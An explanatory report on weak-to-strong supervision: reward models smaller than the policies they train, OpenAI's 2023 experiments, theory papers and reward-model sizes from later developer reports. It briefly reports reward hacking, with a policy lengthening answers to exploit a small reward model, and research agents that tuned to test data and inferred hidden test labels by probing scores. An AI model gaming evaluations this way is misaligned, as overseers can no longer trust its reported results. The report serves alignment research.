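# How weaker models are used to train stronger ones in published frontier training pipelines

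## What counts as a weaker model training a stronger one?

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that build these models routinely use one to help train another. The helper is often the more capable model, as when a developer trains a model that is cheaper to run to reproduce the skills of a larger one. But the helper can also be the smaller, older or less accurate model. A small network may select the web pages that a large model learns from, an older chatbot may write exercises for its successor, and a model with a few billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may grade the answers of a model with hundreds of billions.

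In December 2023, safety researchers at OpenAI published experiments in which weak models supervised stronger ones, as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They studied an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. If developers already do much the same thing in production, researchers working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, can learn from that experience. It would also be relevant to the worry that safety research gives developers new ways to make models more capable. Both points depend on what "weaker" means, and the word can mean at least four different things.

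### Where a second model enters the pipeline

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models whose developers released them with their data and code. The largest has 375 billion (375B) parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Mid-training then continued next-token prediction on a more carefully chosen set of about 1.9 trillion tokens.

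Post-training then turns a text predictor into a model that carries out tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained this way the policy. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned first, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. The K2 developers ran reinforcement learning first, on five specialist copies of their largest model, then merged the copies and fine-tuned last.

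A second model can be used at any of these stages. Before pretraining, it can be used to select the data. A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents to determine which ones to keep, and a proxy model is a small trial version used to predict which data or settings will suit the large run. Ettinger and colleagues made development decisions from small trial models, and had to devise special measures because models that small can score no better than chance on some tasks.

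A weaker model can also write the training data. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from an online course on post-training, defines synthetic data as any training data that comes partly from another AI model. Lambert admits that this definition is very broad. It covers about 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon*. A third job is labelling, such as marking which of two answers is better. Lambert estimates that one such judgment costs one to ten dollars or more from a person and under a cent from a model, which explains much of why models are used. The model still seems to need a minimum level of capability, though. According to Lambert, synthetic data only worked in post-training once GPT-4-class models arrived, because earlier models were too unreliable to write or supervise it.

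Scoring answers is the job of a reward model. In the standard recipe, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt with a mark for the better one. They then train a model to give each answer a single number r, so that the numbers predict the marks:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher about 95% of the time. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Developers can use the scores in reinforcement learning or in rejection sampling, where the policy writes several answers and developers keep only the best as new training examples.

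When developers report "distillation", they usually mean that a stronger model taught a weaker one, which is the reverse of what this report covers. Lambert explains that, strictly, the term means training a student model to match the full set of probabilities that a stronger teacher assigns to the next token. In everyday use, it means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs.

### Four senses of "weaker"

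A helper can be weaker than the model it trains because it has fewer parameters, comes from an earlier generation, is less accurate at the task the other model is learning, or has less access to correct answers. These differences often don't occur together.

Model sizes can be hard to compare because many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any given token. The 375B model in *K2-Horizon* uses about 24 billion parameters per token, while the 32B model in the same family uses all 32 billion. The 32B model therefore has less than a tenth as many parameters in total but uses more of them on each token.

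An older model can also be larger than its successors. The predecessor of the K2-Horizon family had 70 billion parameters, making it larger than five of its six successors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of the new 1.3B model, InstructGPT, to those of the 175B GPT-3 that preceded it.

Accuracy is the sense of "weaker" that matters most for the safety research, but it is hard to apply because the helper and the policy may be doing different tasks. A reward model, for example, has to grade answers but doesn't have to write them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models of 0.6B to 8B parameters trained on 26 million comparisons. People verified a core set, and language models labelled the rest using those human examples as a guide. The 1.7B model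 averaged 75.2 across seven tests of judging, against 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters.

Small reward models can also beat much stronger general-purpose systems at judging answers. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark, a judge mostly has to pick the one good answer out of four. An 8B model from the Skywork series scored 84.1 overall, ahead of two leading commercial models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. The small model beat Gemini by 98.4 to 80.5 at judging whether an answer stays on topic, but lost by 77.6 to 89.8 on mathematics, presumably because a judge often has to do a calculation to check it.

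*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) finds that scores on judging benchmarks did not reliably predict which reward model would train the best policy. It compares reward models of different sizes used to train the same 7B policy. The 72B reward model gave better results, including about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, though the choice made almost no difference for code. Under the 7B reward model, the policy raised its scores largely by writing longer answers, a form of reward hacking in which the policy exploits features that the reward model scores highly instead of improving at what the scores are supposed to measure. The Skywork results therefore show that a small model can judge better than a large one, but they leave open how reliable its judgments would remain when a policy is trained to maximize its scores.

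### Why checking an answer can be easier than producing one

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between producing an answer and checking one. The first is computational. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of work, but checking a proposed answer takes only a multiplication. The second is aesthetic, as when people can recognise great prose without being able to write it. The third is factual. "Is Paris the capital of France?" needs only a yes or a no, whereas "What is the capital of France?" requires picking the right word out of the whole vocabulary.

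The researchers tested the factual kind by teaching invented facts to open models from four families, at two sizes each. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. When the researchers later replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) similarly found that reward models learned to check proposed Hamiltonian cycles accurately while remaining unable to generate them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, and such trips are hard to find but easy to check.

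The evidence from ordinary mathematics needs more careful interpretation. *Hard2Verify* (2025) has three models solve hard, open-ended mathematics problems and then check their own solutions step by step. The models agreed with human graders about the steps more often than they got the steps right, and *Hard2Verify* infers that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the best problem-solvers. But a checker that approved every step without reading it would agree with the graders exactly as often as the steps were right, so agreeing more often than that is a fairly low standard.

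In *SLMJury* (2026), most judges above 3B parameters exceeded 95% accuracy on grade-school mathematics. But the two models being judged solved 95.45% and 82.49% of the problems, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored about 89%.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied when checking stops being easy, using 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and checkers. Mistakes by weak solvers were easier to catch than mistakes by strong ones. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them too, but the benefit depended on difficulty: extra ability made little difference on easy problems, helped steadily on medium ones, and was limited by a threshold on hard ones. These results are awkward for using a small model to grade a large one, because they suggest that a fixed checker misses more mistakes as the policy improves.

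In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) had already paired small checking models with large solvers. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. On new problems, the verifier picked the best of 100 attempts. A large solver with a small verifier did significantly better than a small solver with a large verifier. The team suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse heuristics. Results got worse when a 6B verifier had more than 400 attempts to choose from, which the team attributed to the growing chance that it would rate a wrong solution highly.

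### Who holds the correct answers

That verifier learned from marks that came from an answer key, and much current reinforcement learning uses the key more directly. Liu and colleagues describe rewards computed by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, or by running a program against unit tests, which are short checks that the code does what it should. A model may still be involved, for instance to decide whether "one half" matches 0.5. Even a tiny model that can't do the underlying mathematics could give nearly faultless labels, because it is given the correct answer.

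Human labels also supply outside information, though with more noise. A reward model trained on people's choices gives the policy information it did not have, and the source of that information has little to do with the reward model's size. A supervisor is weak in the full sense only when the labels depend on its judgment alone, so nothing outside corrects its mistakes. OpenAI deliberately created this harder situation in its 2023 experiments.

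Access can even be the only difference between teacher and student. In on-policy self-distillation, which Lambert describes, the two are the same model, so neither is stronger by size, generation or skill, but the teacher's copy also sees a hint. The coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 this way. A judge checked the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found a bug. The model then learned to produce the same continuation without the hint as it did with it.

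### What a developer's report can establish

Most of what outsiders know about these practices comes from developers' technical reports on how they built their models, and those reports leave a great deal out. Many developers publish a model's weights (its finished parameters), but *K2-Horizon* notes that they rarely release the data and decisions behind them. Davidson and colleagues call the training recipes of frontier models largely opaque, and add that even many "open-source" models are released without full disclosure of their data.

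A practice therefore counts as documented only if the developer's report states it, even when the practice would have taken few resources or a competitor is known to use it. If a report mentions a reward model without giving its size, the size is unknown, and guessing that it was small would assume that a weaker model trained a stronger one. An omission also doesn't show that a practice wasn't used, since a developer who never mentions a quality classifier may have used several.

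### One case, classified

Ouyang and colleagues report using a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of three sizes, the largest with 175 billion. The reward model is about 29 times smaller than the largest policy, so by size it is the weaker model.

The reward model and the policy both started from GPT-3 models, and the team fine-tuned both on the same kind of human demonstrations. The reward model is therefore not weaker in the sense of coming from an earlier generation.

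Accuracy at writing and accuracy at judging have to be considered separately. The reward model cannot write an answer, because the team removed the layer that produces words and trained the rest to output one number. The 6B model it was built from was very probably a worse writer than the 175B policy. To test judging, the team trained reward models that predicted the choices of the people who had labeled their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of people they had not learned from 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model is roughly level with a human labeler. These figures don't show how it compares with the 175B policy as a judge.

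The small reward model had better access to correct answers than the policy it helped train. Its training data covered about 33,000 prompts, and labelers ranked four to nine answers for each, yielding 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The policy was trained on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, but during reinforcement learning it learned about the rankings only through the reward model's scores. The reward model had fewer parameters, but describing this as a weak model supervising a strong one obscures the fact that the reward model was trained on information the policy lacked.

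## What did safety researchers' weak-to-strong work propose and find?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen when people can't. Their example is a future system that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Reviewers couldn't reliably judge whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run, so some of their labels would be wrong.

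Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on in 2023, so the OpenAI team used a small language model in place of human supervisors and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Training rewarded the large model for reproducing the small one's labels, mistakes included, but the team hoped it would do better than the small one because pretraining had probably already given it most of the relevant ability. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, training on the weak labels only has to bring out an existing ability, rather than teach the task.

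### Three training runs and one score

The team used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. When they write "GPT-2-level", they mean a small member of this family and not the older model called GPT-2. For each task they made three training runs:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on half of the data, using correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on the other half of the data are the weak labels.
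2. They fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. They called the result the strong ceiling.

The weak supervisor did learn from correct answers, but not on the examples used to train the student.

The score that compares the three runs is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

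PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

A side experiment with images showed that PGR can fall while accuracy rises. The team used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label photographs for training two newer models. The weaker student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. The stronger one reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was about 42%.

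### What plain fine-tuning recovered

The main experiments covered three kinds of task, and the results differed a great deal between them.

The most encouraging results came from 22 standard language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The team turned each one into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was about 25%. The share recovered rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, a hopeful sign for using the method on much stronger models.

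In the chess experiments, models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% with supervisors close to the student in size. Here larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show this loss because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the model before fine-tuning.

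The third task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, using the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Plain fine-tuning usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task gave the worst results of the three and is the closest to what developers do in production.

The experiment still differs from production in an important way, because the student was itself a reward model and Burns and colleagues did not train a policy with it. They listed as an open question whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable when a policy is optimized against it.

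### How far the students copied mistakes

A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. The actual students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they must have been copying some of their supervisors' mistakes.

The student copied more of its supervisor's errors as training went on. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. The team called this "cheating" and did not count it as a usable method, because finding the peak requires the correct labels.

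Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them. The team suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

### Three ways of improving on the weak labels

The most effective method on the language tasks was an added confidence loss, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answer when it disagrees with the supervisor. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target for each question is the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, the target becomes a mixture:

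target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. If the student's own answer, counted as 1, is given a weight α of 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, and the student can keep answering "yes". The student follows the weak labels at first, because α starts at zero. It relies more on its own answers as α rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

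The rounding relies on outside knowledge of how often the correct answer is "yes". The team set the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch of questions counted as "yes", which suits datasets where half of the correct answers are "yes". They considered this balancing practical only for classification with few possible answers. It made little difference for most pairs of models but helped significantly in a few cases.

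The confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It made smaller students slightly worse. Because three quarters of the target comes from the student's own answers, the method presumably works only if those answers are mostly right to begin with.

In bootstrapping, the weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels new data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. The team tried this on chess with two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students. This fits the earlier finding that chess supervision worked well when the gap between supervisor and student was small and badly when it was large. On language tasks, bootstrapping helped only a little in preliminary experiments, and in reward modelling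 it did not help.

For reward modelling, the team found that a different method helped, which they called generative fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations in the preference data, including both the better and the worse answers but not the labels showing which was better. They wanted to make the features of good and bad answers more prominent inside the model, so that training on weak labels could draw them out more easily. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the team gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have provided help that a real weak supervisor could not.

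Many other ideas failed to help, including dropout, low-rank updates and a loss function designed for noisy labels. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once that figure reached 70% to 80%.

### The limits the team stated

Burns and colleagues described two main ways in which their experiments were probably easier than the real problem.

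"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses the term imitation saliency for one difference between its experiments and the training of future models. Future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people train such a model with flawed labels, it may learn to give the labeler's answer even when it could give a better one. The student models in the experiments had no comparable practice in predicting the mistakes of small language models, so they may have been less likely to copy those mistakes.

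The other difficulty is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data probably included many human-written examples of the tasks, such as simple science questions on internet forums. There may be no such examples of superhuman performance, and abilities that are not demonstrated in the pretraining data could be harder to bring out. The image experiment partly addresses this, because those students were pretrained without classification labels and still surpassed AlexNet. But it covers only one task, and image classification does not require superhuman ability.

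None of the methods worked in every setting, and the team described them as proofs of concept "rather than practical solutions we recommend deploying today". Part of their case for the research was that they expected success to have practical uses before superhuman models arrived. If developers could align GPT-4 with only GPT-3-level supervision, they wrote, aligning existing models would become more convenient.

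### When a student surpasses its supervisor

The 2023 experiments did not explain why a model trained to imitate another can outperform it. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) gave an influential explanation: the student improves on its supervisor when it cannot reproduce the supervisor's mistakes without making additional ones.

The researchers tested this on film reviews, using a very crude rule as the supervisor. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly and do no better than it. The researchers instead gave their student numerical representations from a pretrained model, in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. A negative review that contains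 "incredible" then has many correctly labelled negative reviews as neighbours, and the student would find it hard to mislabel that review without also mislabelling some of its neighbours.

On the negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time, while the student was wrong only 4% of the time in the worst of five training runs. The student did not improve on the rule for the positive reviews, where it was wrong 35% of the time compared with the rule's 33%. The wrongly labelled positive reviews also had weaker links to correctly labelled ones, as the theory predicts.

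A supervisor's accuracy is therefore an incomplete guide to its usefulness. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) showed this for a simplified class of students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, and the student's error depends only on whether it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. The student's error is 3 if it can't and 6, worse than the supervisors' average, if it can.

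They also proved that no amount of unlabelled data can show which of these situations applies. Two cases can look identical to someone without the correct answers and still require opposite decisions about whether to trust the student over the supervisor. A limited number of correct labels can resolve the question. This helps developers working on tasks with an answer key, but it helps less with the problem that motivated the OpenAI team, where people may be unable to supply reliable labels at all.

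Training itself also works against improvement. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a lower limit on the student's error:

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C × √(disagreement between them)

Here C is a constant, and the disagreement measures how much the student's predicted probabilities differ from the supervisor's. If the student matches its supervisor, the disagreement is zero and the student gains nothing. A large gain requires a large disagreement, but fine-tuning on weak labels is designed to reduce it. This would explain why early stopping helped in the OpenAI experiments, and why a loss that protects the student's own answers helped even more. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia models, the same student did better when its supervisor was larger.

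For language models, the student's advantage seems to come mainly from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students from 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were models of about 1B parameters from the same families, and the task was to predict which answers people would find more helpful or more harmless. Students trained from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor, although they had as many parameters as the later ones. With later checkpoints, the students' performance rose above the supervisor's and eventually levelled off.

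The same researchers measured how easily a linear classifier could predict the right answer from each pretrained model's internal activations. In one set of tests, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' later success. The close relationship is less surprising given that the team also evaluated the students through a linear layer on top of a frozen model. It still supports the original conjecture that weak labels bring out something the stronger model has already learned.

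A student doesn't strictly need to be larger or better pretrained than its teacher to outperform it. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a linear model in which the teacher and student have the same capacity and training rule. The student can outperform the teacher if the number of weak labels falls in an intermediate range. With too few labels, it learns too little of the useful signal, and with too many, it also reproduces the teacher's noise. When they gave the student more capacity than the teacher, extra labels still eventually removed the advantage under some conditions. They point to a large study of distillation in language models that had found the same pattern. Developers therefore can't assume that collecting more labels from a weak model will always help.

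### Later attempts to close the gap

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found little benefit from keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) revisits this approach, but replaces the supervisor's stated confidence with a separate small predictor that estimates from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is correct. The student trains only on labels that pass this filter, and can then supervise a larger student. Chains of models trained this way outperformed direct training by the original weak model, and the gains accumulated from one step to the next.

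The largest reported improvement came from methods that AI agents devised. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a 0.5B-parameter chat model supervised a 4B model on judging which of two chat answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

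That number should be treated with caution because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test data. Some of them worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers therefore tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop them. The best method worked on both. The other method, which relied on the 4B model's own untrained judgments, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those judgments were much poorer.

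Wen and colleagues also tried one of the successful methods, which had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines the label with the strong model's own preference between the two answers. The result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The strong model's preferences on the production data were too slight to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they didn't elicit those preferences well, because they had the model choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning first.

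## How often is the reward model smaller than the model it trains?

The students in the OpenAI experiments gained least from weak labels when predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Reward models make this prediction in production, so it matters whether they are usually smaller than the models they train. OpenAI used a smaller reward model in 2022, but later developers that disclosed both sizes have generally used one at least as large as the model being trained.

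### Why InstructGPT had a 6B reward model

Ouyang and colleagues trained every InstructGPT policy, from 1.3B to 175B parameters, with the same 6B reward model. They found that 175B reward models could potentially predict people's choices better, but trained less stably and would have required much more compute during reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained reliably across a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

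The instability mattered because the team also used a copy of the reward model as the starting point for the value model, which predicts the reward that an unfinished answer will eventually get. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs this prediction. If an answer turns out better than predicted, PPO makes the tokens that led to it more likely. Because the value model started as a copy, it also had 6B parameters for every policy. Using the same reward model and the same initial value model each time made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

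The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes a reward model that started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. According to an appendix, the final version started instead from a 6B GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets. The team chose this starting point mostly for historical reasons and got similar results from the others.

### From rankings to a trained policy

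To train the reward model, the team minimized a loss computed from pairs of answers:

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the labeler preferred, y₂ is the other answer and r is the score. The function σ converts the difference in scores into a probability, as in the standard recipe that Malik and colleagues set out. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training corrects wrongly ordered pairs most strongly.

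When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each answer appeared in several comparisons. They then kept all the comparisons for each prompt in the same batch. This also took less compute, because the model processed each of nine answers only once to learn from 36 comparisons.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The team set it so that the human demonstrations scored zero on average.

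The policy then learned to maximize a second quantity:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the policy's answer. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before reinforcement learning began. The average of the logarithm of their ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. In the last term, z is a piece of pretraining text. The team added this term because reinforcement learning had made the policy worse at some standard language tasks, and continuing to train it to predict ordinary text reduced this decline.

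The KL penalty was meant to limit how much the policy could exploit mistakes in the reward model, but with β at 0.02 it was fairly weak. If the policy becomes 1,000 times as likely to give a particular answer as it was at the start, the penalty for that answer is only about 0.14 points, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. Exploiting a mistake that raises the answer's score by more than that still increases the total reward.

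A small reward model is appealing because it takes less compute to run. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Scoring a response of 1,000 tokens, roughly the longest that InstructGPT allowed, therefore takes about 12 trillion operations with a 6B reward model and about 350 trillion, or 29 times as many, with a 175B one.

The reduction in computation over the whole run is smaller because the 175B policy must still generate the answers, its original version must process them for the KL penalty, and training the policy takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Using 6B reward and value models instead of 175B ones cuts the total by about 40%, on a rough count that includes training the value model but not the extra pretraining text.

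### What developers have disclosed since

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a reward model built on the pretrained checkpoint, the version of the model before post-training. This suggests that the reward model was the same size as the model it trained. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B* (2024) reports using a 340B reward model to train a 340B model. NVIDIA has since disclosed the sizes for two more models in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

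| Model | Largest policy | Reward model | Reward model compared with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 175B | 6B | 29 times smaller |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 405B | Built on the pretrained checkpoint | Probably the same size |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 340B | 340B | Same size |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) | 31.6B | 235B | About 7 times larger |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) | 550B | 550B | Same size |

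NVIDIA built the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The reward model is about seven times larger than the policy it trains, both in total parameters (235 billion versus 31.6 billion) and in parameters used per token (22 billion versus 3.2 billion). It is a generative model that compares two possible replies to a conversation, scoring each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and then rating from 1 to 6 which reply is better and by how much.

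NVIDIA trained this judge by reinforcement learning too, with a reward that falls as its scores move away from the labels:

reward = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong) − error in first score − error in second score − error in ranking

A judge that is off by one point on both the first score and the ranking gets −2. The labels came from two preference datasets and a set of synthetic safety examples.

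*Nemotron 3 Nano* justifies this choice by saying that generative reward models generalize better than those that output a single number, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. This supports using a judge that reasons, but a smaller model could also reason. Size probably mattered too, since NVIDIA describes the reward model as "large and accurate".

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses a reward model based on the 235B Qwen3. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained a new variant of the Ultra reward model for its next generation of models, and penalized the variant for long reasoning so that it would take less compute to run. Nemotron 3.5 Super has 120B parameters (*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, 2026). If the variant kept Ultra's 550B parameters, it is more than four times as large as Super.

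This newer pipeline does use a smaller model, Google's open Gemma 4 31B, as a common point of comparison. When NVIDIA trained an "alignment teacher", a specialist in chat, the reward model compared each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Gemma. Because the reward model judges how good each answer is, Gemma's answer can be useful without being better than the teacher's.

### Was the small reward model an early economy?

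InstructGPT is the only model in the table with a reward model smaller than its largest policy. But three of the four later cases come from NVIDIA, whose teams reuse one another's methods, so the table can't show how common small reward models are across the industry. It shows that some developers now use much larger ones, and OpenAI's 2022 reasons for using a small one have become weaker.

One of those reasons was the need for a stable value model. Nemotron 3 Nano's reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't use one. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, 16 in this case, and the algorithm compares each score with the average for the group:

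advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The group average replaces the value model's prediction, so developers no longer need a reward model that they can turn into a good value model.

Large open models have also made it easier to obtain a strong judge. The developer of a 30B policy can train a finished 235B model to judge its outputs. The developer of the largest model available doesn't have this option, which may be why the reward models for the biggest policies in the table are the same size as the policies.

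NVIDIA has reduced the computation its reward models use without making them smaller. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it arranged the 16 answers to each prompt in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which takes 16 judgments instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. In the newer pipeline, it trained the reward model to reason more briefly.

### When a smaller judge is enough

Group-relative training makes judging easier in one respect, because scoring every answer too high or too low by the same amount does no harm. A judge that gives three answers 5, 6 and 7 produces the same advantages as one that gives them 2, 3 and 4. The judge only has to put the policy's answers in the right order, with roughly the right distances between them.

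A developer can make the job even easier by having a stronger model work out in advance what a good answer should contain. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon with a 32B Qwen2.5 policy. They used larger models to write reference answers, and a 235B model to compare stronger answers with the policy's own and turn the differences into a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge can mark as met or not met.

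The wording of the criteria determines how much the judge needs to know. Suppose the question is why water expands when it freezes. A judge has to know the science to decide whether an answer gives a "scientifically accurate explanation", but only has to read the answer to check whether it mentions that hydrogen bonding causes the expansion. Judges agreed with one another more often on criteria of the second kind, though the team had only 59 examples of the first kind and more than 5,000 of the second.

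The researchers then trained the same policy with three different judges and kept everything else the same. The judges were the 235B model, a 32B model from the same Qwen3 series, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of answer quality, the policies scored 71.2, 71.9 and 70.4 respectively, up from 68.6 before reinforcement learning. On a Chinese legal benchmark, they scored 41.3, 42.8 and 41.3, up from 37.1. On creative writing, the policy trained with the 32B judge scored 38.5, slightly below the 39.5 of the one trained with the 235B judge.

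Zhang and colleagues concluded that a judge's reliability in applying a rubric matters more than its general capability. The experiment supports this for judges of 32B and above. But the smallest judge was as large as the policy and a generation newer, so none of the judges was smaller than the model it trained. Larger models had also supplied most of the knowledge through the rubrics.

Researchers at Meta found a similar effect when they gave the judge the correct answer. In a study of many pairings, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a 1.7B Qwen3 policy on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers simple rules can't check. The policy averaged 35.2% on five mathematics competitions before this training. Its later scores depended on who judged its work and whether the judge could see the correct answer:

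| Judge | Policy's score, judge without the answer | Policy's score, judge with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge this policy | 43.4% | 43.2% |

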